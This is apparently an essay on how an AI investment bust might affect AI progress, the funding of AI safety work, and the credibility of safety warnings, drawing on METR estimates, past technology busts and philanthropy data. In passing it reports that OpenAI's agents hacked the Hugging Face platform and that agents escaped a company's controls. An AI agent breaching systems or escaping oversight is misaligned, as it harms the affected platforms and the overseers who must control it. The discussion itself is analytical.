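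The equations from Whitfill and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how large the jump could be. They estimate that algorithms had been improving about 3.5-fold a year, though the uncertainty runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold. If compute did not grow for two years and β is 1, algorithms would improve 3.5-fold over the whole two years, which is normally one year's progress. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute normally grows 4.1-fold a year, or about 17-fold over two years. If developers then made up that growth all at once, the time horizon would become 3.6 times as long, and they would be only about six months behind where they would have been without the bust.

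Such an outcome could be worse for safety than steady progress. People would gain six months in total but lose the chance to study the intermediate systems and learn from them what was coming.

A jump this large is unlikely because nobody can buy 17 times as much compute at once. Chipmakers would cancel factories during a bust and then need years to build them. The danger is greater if companies finish the data centers and leave them idle, as telecom companies did with fiber-optic cable around 2000, because a developer with new funding could then rent the idle chips within days.

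### AI that does AI research

The Whitfill model also excludes what some researchers call a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI at an increasing pace without more hardware. If AI can do the research, progress would depend less on the additional hardware that a bust would make harder to fund.

The best evidence on how far this has gone is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, examined internal data and held about 15 interviews. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up, and they were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused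 it.

The public can't fully check these conclusions. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. The main public evidence is a combined benchmark score that rose 1.9 times as fast as before. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was only 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny.

Even so, the finding contradicts a strict version of the Whitfill model, in which progress can't speed up unless compute growth does. METR's time horizons suggest the same. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. At the old pace, that would have grown to about 7 hours by November 2026. METR reported 27 hours, though it had switched to harder tasks in the meantime.

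Part of the increase may come from a change in training methods. Epoch AI found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, improved two to three times as fast as earlier models on three of four measures. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) attributed the faster pace partly to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute and could no longer expand so quickly. The slowdown had not come by November 2026, when time horizons were still growing about tenfold a year, the rate the paper had reported.

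In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated how much AI must be speeding up the work of Anthropic's researchers. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress comes from both training compute and algorithms, so doubling the overall pace of progress requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Better algorithms come from both labor and experiments. If these matter equally, progress in algorithms varies with the square root of labor, so labor must speed up by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find, which led her to a final guess of about ten times. Anthropic staff informally reported about 12 times.

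METR researcher Kwa (2026) concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output, based on Anthropic's staff producing eight times as much code as in 2021–2024. That is a minimum for one kind of help, so it is consistent with Cotra's figure but does little to confirm it.

In Cotra's simple model, a bust that halved the compute for experiments would slow algorithmic progress by about 29%. If AI then doubled researchers' effective labor again, that would offset the loss. This offset is the most serious objection to the idea that a bust would slow dangerous AI progress, and the objection gets stronger as AI does more of the research.

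But AI agents that do research need chips too. Unlike a human researcher, who can think about a problem without a data center, an agent stops working when its developer can't pay for compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists the compute that runs these agents as a possible bottleneck, along with the compute for experiments and training.

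Cunningham and colleagues also estimated whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in compute or human labor, which is close to what would happen in a severe bust. It could do so only if each one-point rise in a standard index of AI capability made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, so progress would slow down if compute stopped growing. They call this a rough calculation and think the effect has been rising. They published it in September 2026, before METR reported how much Anthropic had sped up.

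*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) includes AI research from the start, and that research still needs compute. In most of its simulations, software accounts for the majority of progress toward AGI. But better coding helps less and less as a developer runs short of compute for experiments. In some simulations, progress stops accelerating, and developers need more compute to reach superintelligence.

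Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasizes that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic. He takes this as a sign that AI may soon improve itself with little human help. But Anthropic's compute was growing throughout the period METR studied, so the finding is weak evidence about what would happen if that growth stopped.

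In the earlier example, AI would reach a one-month time horizon in 9.5 months if compute stayed on trend, and in 19 months if compute growth halved and progress depended on compute alone. If instead AI research labor caused the whole drop in doubling time from seven months to 3.6, and a bust left this labor untouched, halving compute growth would slow only the older, compute-driven part of progress. AI would then reach the one-month horizon in about 13 months. The true delay from halving compute growth is probably between three and nine months, because AI researchers depend partly on the compute that developers would lose. A deeper cut in compute would cause a longer delay.

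## What earlier busts did to the technologies they had financed

The delays in the last section are calculated, because no bust has yet cut off funding for today's AI developers. For evidence of what happens to a technology when its funders leave, people look mainly to the dot-com and telecom bust of 2000–2002 and two slumps in AI research known as AI winters.

| | Dot-com and telecom, 2000–2002 | AI winter from 1973 | AI winter from 1987 |
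|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | The Nasdaq share index fell 78% | There was hardly an AI industry to price | The market for AI workstations collapsed |
| Research money | US venture capital fell by about 80% | Britain stopped funding AI at most universities | The US military cut its AI program, and grants became scarcer |
| Technical progress | Continued, but new network equipment came late | Continued | Stalled for expert systems, continued for neural networks |
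| Use | Internet traffic about doubled every year | There was little use to lose | Companies dropped most expert systems |
| Recovery | 15 years for the Nasdaq | About 10 years for British funding | About 25 years for conference attendance |

### The dot-com and telecom bust

The Nasdaq peaked at 5,048.62 on March 10, 2000, reached its low in October 2002, and did not pass its peak until April 2015. Online shops such as Pets.com and Webvan ran out of money and closed. Amazon lost more than 90% of its market value but survived. US venture capital investment fell from more than $100 billion in 2000 to about $20 billion in 2003. Research spending at established companies fell far less. US businesses cut research and development spending by about 4% in 2002, still the largest fall since records began in 1953.

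Telecom companies had made the biggest physical investments. In the five years after a 1996 law opened US telecom markets to competition, they put more than $500 billion into fiber-optic cable, switches and wireless networks. They borrowed most of the money, some of it from their own equipment suppliers. Many believed a claim, which the carrier WorldCom helped to spread, that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who worked at AT&T, found that it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic would grow about 2,000-fold at the rate WorldCom claimed, but only about eightfold at the rate Odlyzko found.

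Demand was doubling every year, but the carriers still had far more fiber than they needed. By a widely quoted estimate, less than 3% of US long-distance fiber was in use in 2001. At that growth rate, traffic would have taken about five years to fill the rest, and engineers were learning to send more data through each fiber. The rapid growth of AI revenue therefore doesn't rule out a bust if companies have built for even faster growth.

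Global Crossing, which had laid cables under several oceans, went bankrupt in January 2002. WorldCom followed in July after an accounting fraud. Its bankruptcy was then the largest in US history. Bondholders of failed telecom companies recovered just over 20 cents on the dollar, about half of what traders usually assume when they price insurance on debt like Oracle's.

The cables laid during the telecom boom stayed in the ground after the crash, and new owners bought them cheaply. A Singaporean company bought 61.5% of Global Crossing for $250 million. Because the new owners had paid so little, they could charge less, and the wholesale price of internet capacity fell by more than 80% between 2000 and 2004. US online retail sales rose from about $28 billion in 2000 to $45 billion in 2002, during the crash. YouTube, which needed cheap capacity, started in 2005.

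The bust did slow the development of next-generation network equipment. Dozens of startups had been designing chips for it, but carriers put off their upgrades for years and most of the startups went bankrupt. A similar AI bust might delay the next generation of models while more and more people used the existing ones, so it would do more to limit the dangers of future systems than the misuse of present ones.

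### The Lighthill report

AI research in the 1970s had few customers and depended on governments. In the United States, most federal support came from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and other military offices, according to the National Academies. In Britain, funding came largely from the Science Research Council, which asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to assess the field. In his 1973 report, Lighthill approved of factory automation and of computer models in psychology and neurology, but dismissed research into AI for its own sake, according to the Royal Society's *brain boxes* (2025).

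Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, used Lighthill's papers to show that he was less independent than he appeared and that the council had steered him from the start. The historian Thomas Haigh goes further. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, he writes that the council wanted grounds to stop funding Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh.

Britain then ended its support for AI at most universities, though work continued at a few, including Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex. Large-scale funding returned in 1983, when fear of Japanese competition led the government to start a £350 million computing program. In the United States, DARPA canceled a speech recognition contract worth $3 million a year in 1974, because the system understood words only in a particular order. But Congress had also told the agency to fund only research with a military purpose.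 That rule came from worries during the Vietnam War about the military's power over universities, not from AI's results.

Haigh doubts that there was an AI winter in the 1970s. Membership of the main American computing society's AI group rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, or about 23% a year. Joining a society costs little, so membership growth is not evidence about research budgets, and Haigh allows that the most famous laboratories may have suffered. The growth does suggest that cuts at a few well-funded places did not drive people out of the field.

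Lighthill claimed in 1982 that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish. That is hard to believe because, as Agar notes, two reviewers recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities that October.

### Expert systems and Lisp machines

The next boom was in expert systems, programs that apply hundreds or thousands of rules collected from human experts. The best known, XCON, worked out which parts the computer maker DEC needed for each customer's order. DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, according to another article by Haigh, *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) reports that companies were investing about $1 billion a year in the field by 1985. Some bought Lisp machines, expensive workstations designed to run Lisp, the programming language most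 AI researchers used.

At a conference in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which the military program collapsed, every startup failed, large companies lost interest and researchers hurriedly renamed their projects. He thought this unlikely, but much of it happened. The market for Lisp machines, worth about half a billion dollars, collapsed in 1987 and disappeared within roughly a year, because ordinary workstations could do the same work for far less money.

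Expert systems declined more slowly. They were unreliable outside narrow subjects and could not learn, so people had to keep rewriting the rules. By 1989, DEC needed 59 technical staff to maintain its systems, and few other companies could afford that. Senator lists four of the most prominent expert system companies, none of which exists today.

DARPA gave up on its flagship project, a self-driving military vehicle, at the end of 1987. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* recounts that after about 1990 the rest of DARPA's AI program was absorbed into a government initiative for supercomputers and networks. Most professors kept their jobs but had less grant money for students and young researchers. According to Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms*, attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its low around 1999 and fully recovered only in the early 2010s.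 In South Korea, however, funding and publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

Much of the research carried on under other names. Software companies sold rule-based programs as "business logic". IBM continued its statistical work on speech recognition, which it had never thought of as AI. Researchers working on neural networks, the kind of system behind today's AI, usually called their field machine learning or pattern recognition. In 1986, the year conference attendance peaked, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed how to train networks with several layers. Ten years later, banks were using neural networks to read the numbers on checks. In 2012, Hinton and two students won an image recognition contest with a neural network by such a wide margin that investors came back.

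Researchers developed most of the methods behind today's AI during the AI winter. Haigh thinks the slump even helped, because the loss of faith in rule-based AI made room for other ideas. It is hard to know whether more money would have produced those ideas sooner, since neural networks also needed faster computers and more data, which arrived regardless of AI budgets.

The work survived partly because it was cheap. Hinton's team trained its 2012 network on two graphics cards made for video games, whereas training a frontier model takes a data center. The 1990s are good evidence that people would keep having ideas during a bust, but not that anyone would keep training frontier models. If language models lost favor as expert systems did, researchers might turn to other kinds of AI, and safety techniques designed for language models might not work on them.

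### The study of 51 innovations

People who expect an AI bubble often cite *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu, Sorescu and colleagues, 2018), which found that 37 of 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000 (73%) led to one. The paper used statistical tests to look for bubbles in the share prices of the companies that introduced the innovations, after the products went on sale. The bubbles were larger when the innovation was more radical, when the public knew more about it, and when it made other products more valuable, as smartphones did for apps. AI fits all three descriptions.

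The companies usually sold new shares during the bubble, and sold more when the bubble was bigger. Their shares also beat the market from the start of the bubble to its end, which Sorescu and colleagues take as a sign that the innovations were valuable despite the bubbles. But this result depends on buying early. If a share rises from $100 to $500 and then falls to $150, someone who bought at the start has gained 50%, while someone who bought at the top has lost 70%.

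The finding has other limits:

- A bubble in this study is a rapid rise in share prices followed by a fall. That can happen when investors were reasonable and the news turned bad, so it is a looser standard than prices far above plausible earnings.
- All 51 were major innovations, so the study can't show how often a bubble forms around a technology that fails.
- The count depends on what qualifies as major. An earlier version, Sorescu, Sorescu and colleagues (2014), in *Two Centuries of Epochal Innovation and Stock Market Bubbles*, covered only 16 innovations.
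- The share prices belong to the innovating companies. They do not show what happened to imitators, lenders or workers, so they can't support the remark in *The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust* that most such bubbles "have not been calamitous".

*Bubbles and the Value of Innovation* (Haddad, Ho and Loualiche, 2022), a study of more than a million patents, is less encouraging. During bubbles, an innovation raised its creator's share price by 40% more than later results justified. Competitors' share prices hardly moved, even though the innovation hurt their profits. Investors could easily be making the same mistake now by valuing several AI developers without accounting for the harm each could do to the others' profits.

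The economist Randall Morck argues that manias may still be good for society, because companies normally invest too little in innovation and a mania may make up for that even though the investors lose money. This argument assumes that more of the technology is better. Anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast to be safe would see the extra investment as part of the problem, and a bust would not undo what that investment had already paid for.

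### Where the comparisons fail

Fiber and rails last for decades, so their owners could wait for demand to catch up. AI chips lose their value much sooner. If a dollar buys 35% more compute each year, then after five years new chips do about 4.5 times as much for the same money, and the old ones are worth little even if they have never been used. Only the buildings and power connections would keep much of their value. This reduces the danger that idle data centers will enable a sudden jump in AI capability when funding returns, especially if that takes five years rather than one.

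Unlike WorldCom and Global Crossing, Google and Microsoft could survive a bust on profits from their other businesses, but they might still stop investing in AI. Texas Instruments and Xerox also had other businesses, and both abandoned Lisp machines when the market for them collapsed.

Corporate investment in AI is also far larger now. Senator cites an estimate of $252 billion for 2024, more than 80 times the 1985 figure after adjusting for inflation. In the 1970s and 1980s, one government agency could end a large part of the field's funding with a single decision. Nobody has that power over AI investment now, but a scare in the financial markets could have a similar effect.

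The most important difference between the two busts is why investors pulled out. By 1987, expert systems had failed to do what their makers promised, and more funding would not have enabled them to learn. In 2000, the internet worked, but investors had paid too much and built too much. By late 2026, AI models were improving faster than they had a year earlier, so a bust in the near future would probably resemble the one in 2000 more than the one in 1987.

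### Which bust each precedent describes

The telecom crash is the best guide to a bust in which share prices fall and lenders stop lending while the technology keeps working. If AI followed the same course, some heavily indebted companies would fail, stronger companies would buy the failed ones' data centers cheaply, prices would drop and use would keep growing. That would give less extra time to prepare for dangerous AI than a repeat of any of the other precedents.

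The collapse of expert systems is a guide to what would happen if models stopped improving. Such a slump could last decades and give safety researchers far more time, though they might spend it studying the wrong kind of system. The 51 innovations are evidence only about share prices, and they show that a bubble is normal for an important technology.

Lighthill's report has little bearing on companies with paying customers. It is more relevant to AI safety research, a small field with so few funders that one of them changing its mind can close a laboratory.

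## The argument that a bust would starve safety work of money

Philanthropists pay for most AI safety work outside AI companies, and many of them hold large stakes in technology companies. A bust would leave them with less to give. The AI companies that employ many of the other safety researchers would run short of money at the same time.

### Who pays for safety work

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest funder of AI safety work. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its AI safety commitments rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025 and should pass $1 billion in 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Some of these commitments cover several years, so it will probably pay out less than it commits in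 2026.

The table uses estimates from *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people who seek or give grants. The figures are rough, and some money appears twice because funders also give to one another.

| Funder | Expected AI safety grants in 2026 | Main source of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | Moskovitz and Tuna |
| Longview Philanthropy | $350 million | Wealthy donors whom it advises |
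| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | Its stake in OpenAI |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $100 million | Its own investments |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $30 million | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype |
| Schmidt Sciences | $20 million | Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and his wife, Wendy |
| Lightcone Commons | $20 million | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |
| Four smaller funds | about $20 million | Many donors |

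The total is about $1.8 billion, compared with roughly $550 million in 2025, and more than half comes from Coefficient Giving. The OpenAI Foundation's share is the hardest to interpret because it is an estimate based on grants announced so far and includes work on biosecurity, cybersecurity and how AI affects young people.

Governments spend much less. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the best funded, had a budget of about £66 million in 2025. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, says such institutes have struggled to keep their staff (Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving, who had been the British institute's chief scientist.

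AI companies probably spend heavily on safety too, but they don't publish comparable budgets.

### How much of the money depends on AI shares

Several of these funders invested early in Anthropic. Tallinn led the company's first large funding round, in 2021, and Moskovitz, Schmidt and the organization now called Macroscopic Ventures joined him. The funders that these investors support, together with the OpenAI Foundation, account for about four fifths of the expected grants in the table. A bust wouldn't necessarily wipe out that whole share, because Moskovitz's fortune came mainly from Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, earns most of its money from advertising. Nobody has published how much of each donor's wealth is in AI.

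Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally. This reduced their conflict of interest, but the nonprofit still has less to give if Anthropic's shares fall.

Having several funders therefore gives a safety organization only limited protection. The safety research organization FAR.AI announced more than $30 million in commitments in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its main supporters included Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. These three can make different decisions about whom to support, which protects FAR.AI if one changes its priorities. But the people behind all three invested in Anthropic in 2021, so a fall in AI shares could make them all poorer.

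Anthropic's stock offering in November 2026 created a much larger pool of possible donations. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes its three parts:

- Anthropic gave 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company, to its own Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $74 billion on November 23.
- Employees have pledged about $23 billion of shares, and Anthropic would add about $53 billion in matching gifts. Both estimates assume a share price of $95.
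- The seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price of $83. These pledges are not legally binding.

The value of these gifts changes quickly. By December 4, Anthropic's shares were about 45% above the offer price, according to Forlini, which made the Public Benefit Fund's stake worth about $102 billion. Anthropic's board may also give the fund another 2% of the company each time the company's value grows by half from a set baseline, reportedly the offer price. A 50% rise from $83 could therefore take the fund from $70 billion to $148 billion, because it would hold more shares, each worth more.

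Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. The founders have not chosen recipients, and Anthropic has announced no timetable for its fund. But if 1% of the employees' pledges and matching gifts went to AI safety, that would be $760 million, or about 40% of the table's total for 2026.

Most employees can't sell or donate the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November. If a bust came first, it would shrink this money before any safety organization received it. That could still do harm, because Coefficient Giving is encouraging organizations to expand, partly to be ready for new donors. If those donors never appear, the organizations will have hired people they can't afford to keep.

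Some of this exposure is a choice. In February 2026, Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares, but buyers reportedly struggled to find willing sellers. *most donors get risk wrong* argues that staff underrate the danger of relying on one company. It cites a study by Hendrik Bessembinder of about 26,000 US stocks since 1926, in which 4% of companies accounted for the whole market's net gain. Anthropic may be among that 4%, but its employees already depend on it for their salaries.

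### From share prices to grants

Todd made the argument about funding in 2024, when Coefficient Giving's AI safety budget was about a sixth of what it is now. He pointed out that many safety donors held AI shares and that a crash in those shares would probably coincide with falls in other risky investments, such as cryptocurrency. Donors might then lose half their wealth. Organizations would have to cut projects, which would hurt morale. Low morale could lead to quarrels and bad press, making fundraising even harder.

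The probability of such a crash is uncertain. Todd estimated from option prices that Nvidia had about a 15% chance of losing more than half its value within a year, but a reader who used a different measure got about 5%. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely frontier developers were to lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported getting 10% from Anthropic's model Claude, and would have guessed higher if anything.

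Suppose a fund has $10 billion, 60% of it in AI shares. If those shares halve and nothing else changes, the fund loses $3 billion, or 30%. If its other investments also fall by a quarter, it loses 40%, so Todd's point about other risky assets matters.

How much grantees lose depends on how the fund decides what to spend. The table shows a 30% loss, assuming that the fund gave away $1 billion a year before the crash and that its investments earn 10% a year afterwards.

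| Spending rule | First year after the crash | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of current assets | $700 million | $700 million | $700 million |
| 10% of average assets over three years | $900 million | $800 million | $700 million |
| A fixed $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |

Under the first rule, grantees lose 30% at once. The second gives them two years to adjust. The third protects them completely until the fund runs out of money, which would take about 13 years, since it earns only $700 million in the first year and spends $1 billion. A donor who thinks the next few years will decide whether AI goes well might reasonably accept that.

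Existing promises also affect who loses money. If the fund uses the first rule and has already promised $600 million of its yearly budget to current grantees, the money available for new grants falls by 75%, from $400 million to $100 million. Established organizations would lose nothing at first. Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for the research group Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. Grants like these would keep the recipients going through a short bust.

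Two other things would reduce the harm to safety work. Coefficient Giving reports that staff time, more than money, limits how fast it can expand, so a moderate loss might not change its grants much. A bust would also probably make safety work cheaper by lowering chip prices and researchers' salaries. Coefficient Giving pays for larger compute budgets and for salaries that compete with those of AI companies.

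"Starve" is also too strong a word for what a moderate bust would do. If Coefficient Giving halved its $1 billion in AI safety commitments, they would still be higher than in 2025 and almost three times their 2024 level. But a cut could close organizations that had expanded to match the larger budget. Berger says organizations like Redwood Research, which helped OpenAI investigate how its agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, would clearly not exist without philanthropy. Stan (2026) concludes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what investors think those companies are worth.

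### The collapse of FTX

Safety organizations have already been through one funding crash. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, supported effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has long funded AI safety. His foundation started the Future Fund in February 2022, and by September the fund had committed about $160 million to AI safety and other causes. FTX went bankrupt that November, and a court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The Future Fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund probably could not honor many of its grants.

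Some recipients had hired people or turned down other money because of those promises. Grants already paid were also at risk, because a bankruptcy court can order recipients to return the money to creditors. Effective Ventures, a group of charities that included 80,000 Hours, agreed to pay back nearly $27 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organization, said it would return a $1.25 million grant.

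Open Philanthropy invited organizations that had lost FTX money to apply for replacement grants. But it paused most new commitments in AI safety and related fields, and said it would have to be more selective. It also had less to give, because Meta's shares fell by 64% in 2022. The two largest funders lost money in the same year, for mostly unrelated reasons. Meta's shares nearly tripled in 2023, and safety funding was growing quickly again by 2025.

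A fall in AI shares would be less drastic for any one donor, because shares that halve are still worth half, whereas Bankman-Fried's fortune all but disappeared. Jeff Kaufman of the biosecurity organization SecureBio also said in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* that courts would have no reason to reclaim donations that Anthropic employees had made from legitimately earned shares. But FTX's bankruptcy mainly ruined one donor, while an AI bust could hurt nearly all the large ones at once. In AI safety, effective altruists still rely on Coefficient Giving for more than half of the money, although the head of one animal welfare charity told Pollard that they had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder.

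### Mission hedging

Some donors deliberately hold AI shares, a strategy called mission hedging. They reason that the shares will be worth most when AI is advancing fastest, which is also when safety work is most urgent. If AI disappoints, they will have less money but also less need for it. One of Chen's commenters similarly suggested that a crash might be tolerable because money for safety would matter much less afterwards.

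Suppose a donor has $100 million, and AI is equally likely to advance fast, in which case AI shares rise by half, or to slow, in which case they fall by half. Suppose also that a dollar spent on safety does three times as much good when AI is advancing fast. A donor who holds AI shares will have $150 million if AI advances fast and $50 million if it slows, so the average good done is (150 × 3 + 50) ÷ 2 = 250. For a donor who keeps cash, it is (100 × 3 + 100) ÷ 2 = 200. Holding the shares therefore does 25% more good, even though on average they make no profit.

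Mission hedging fails when shares fall but AI keeps advancing. The donor then has $50 million when $100 million would have been most useful. If AI keeps advancing quickly after half of all crashes, the average advantage of holding the shares drops from 25% to 10%.

A crash that hits donors before it slows AI is quite likely. Internet use kept growing through the telecom bust, and data centers already under construction would probably keep AI advancing for the first year of an AI bust. Donors would lose their money at once, while any extra time for safety work would come later, if at all.

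A bust could even make money for safety work more valuable. *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* argues that AI companies would then be too weak and distracted to resist efforts to restrict them. A donor who believes this should want investments that rise when AI shares fall, which is the opposite of mission hedging. One of Todd's readers suggested such a portfolio for people who think humanity's best hope is a crash that gives it more time.

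### The conflict of interest

Another reader objected that safety donors who own AI shares are like climate donors who invest in oil companies. The reader argued that these safety donors may be reluctant to support a pause in AI development, or laws strict enough to hurt the companies, because their own wealth would fall. Someone else suggested holding the shares in a charitable fund to limit donors' personal gain. The first reader replied that donors would still want the fund to grow, since most people would like to be able to give away a billion dollars.

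Todd took the objection seriously and said he felt uneasy, but he thought selling the shares would cost too much. If AI transforms the economy, he argued, AI companies might go from 5% of the stock market to more than 50%. If the market doubled from $100 to $200 meanwhile, the AI part would grow 20-fold, from $5 to $100. Someone who had invested in the whole market would then end up with a tenth as much as someone who had put the same amount into AI shares. He doubted that the conflict of interest made donors' money ten times less useful. He added that selling would not protect donors from a crash, because their other investments would probably fall too.

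His calculation depends on donors being able to sell their shares and spend the money in time. The objector thought AI shares might soar only a few months before AI became uncontrollable, which would make the gains worthless. Most of Anthropic's employees face a version of this problem now, because they can't use their shares before spring.

Similar conflicts affect the organizations that receive the money. Anthropic's safety policy recommends that outside bodies review its claims, but Holden Karnofsky, who led work on that policy, has noted that Anthropic employees could become major donors to such reviewers. As of March 2026, METR refused money from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major risk decisions, according to Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI did accept money from large AI companies. Groups that campaign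 to stop AI development, such as PauseAI, expected little from Anthropic's staff, so a fall in Anthropic's shares would cost them less than it would cost the organizations that work with the company.

### Safety teams inside AI companies

Donors can decide to keep giving during a bust, but a company that is losing money has to cut something. There is little evidence about what frontier developers would cut, because none of them has been through a bust.

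OpenAI's record suggests that promises to safety teams are unreliable even when money is plentiful. In July 2023, the company promised 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to its superalignment team, which was working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. Fortune reported that the team never received it, and OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. Investors were eager to fund OpenAI throughout that period. The team didn't get the computing power because other projects wanted the same chips, and a bust would make that competition harsher.

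The closest precedent for cuts under financial pressure is Microsoft's behavior after technology shares fell in 2022, when it reduced spending on AI oversight while spending more on AI itself. During layoffs of 10,000 people in early 2023, it eliminated a team that helped product designers apply its principles for responsible AI. That January, it also announced a new investment of several billion dollars in OpenAI. However, the team worked more on everyday harms than on severe ones, and Microsoft kept a separate office that set its AI rules.

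Some safety work would probably survive a bust because companies need it to sell their products. Customers don't want agents that delete their files or leak their data, and regulators may require tests before a release. Long-term research is easier to cut, especially if it concerns systems that don't exist yet. Now that Anthropic has public shareholders, it may find such research harder to defend when profits fall.

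Much useful research needs no special access to a frontier developer's models. Researchers can study open-weight models, which anyone can download. In August 2026, the AI developer Thinking Machines Lab offered up to $50,000 of computing credits per project for such work. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) suggested training models to get better at defending against cyberattacks without getting much better at carrying them out. Mathematical work on safety needs even less computing power. Coefficient Giving recently gave $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medalist, start an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on safety.

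Other research is possible only with a developer's cooperation. Researchers may need access to a closed model's internal workings, training records and earlier versions to learn how it came to behave badly. They need a company's logs to study how agents escaped its controls. After a bust, a philanthropist could hire researchers whom OpenAI or Anthropic had laid off, but could not give them access to the models they had studied there.

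## The argument that a bust would discredit warnings about AI

Safety organizations that kept their funding through a bust could still lose influence. If politicians took a crash as proof that AI had been hype, they would be less willing to listen to warnings that it could become dangerous.

### Leicht's case

Leicht expects AI progress to survive a bust, but he is less confident that the reputations of the experts who advise governments on AI would. Most of them earned their credibility by correctly predicting that AI would improve faster than others expected. To show policymakers how important AI would be, they kept citing the most impressive test results and the largest investments, and seldom mentioned reasons for doubt. Policymakers who then saw AI shares collapse would probably conclude that the experts had exaggerated. Because policymakers keep notes of past meetings, an expert who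 suddenly sounded more cautious would look unreliable too.

Investors can lose money even if the experts are right about the technology. Nobody can invest in AI progress itself, only in particular companies, and some of those companies can succeed only if others fail. Many startups, for example, build products on top of other companies' models. If the model developers come to dominate the market, their own products will squeeze out the startups. If models become a cheap commodity instead, the developers will earn much less. Investors have funded both the startups and the developers, and some will sell once it becomes clear which outcome is coming.

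A sell-off could then lead to more selling, because AI companies depend on governments for permits, favorable rules and large orders. Officials who began to think AI was overrated would do less to help the industry. That would worry investors, and the resulting fall in prices would seem to confirm the officials' doubts.

Leicht expects four losses:

- People who argue that AI will transform society would lose credibility, above all the AI companies, which have made the boldest predictions in public.
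- Policies that favor the industry, such as faster permits for data centers, would lose support. Environmentalists, copyright advocates and trade unions would say that officials had fallen for Silicon Valley's fantasies.
- Proposals to prevent AI catastrophes would be harder to defend, because they often make sense only to people who expect very fast progress. Leicht thought they already lacked a political home, since the right disliked regulation and the left distrusted Silicon Valley's forecasts.
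- Populist campaigns against AI would become more attractive, because politicians could use the crash to dismiss anyone who made serious claims about its effects.

Less government help for data centers might reduce the danger by slowing AI development. Safety would suffer mainly if rules to prevent catastrophes lost support, because the models that made those rules necessary would still exist.

Leicht reads Altman's bubble remark of August 2025 as a hedge against this, clever but too obvious to work on policymakers. He doesn't advise others to copy it, because skeptics would cite their new caution as more evidence that the boom was ending. He advises experts who had tied their reputations to fast progress to "do nothing", keeping out of sight during a bust and returning when interest revives. Even if they could truthfully say that they had predicted technical progress and not share prices,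 he argues, this would only remind people of their earlier enthusiasm.

### The disappointment with GPT-5

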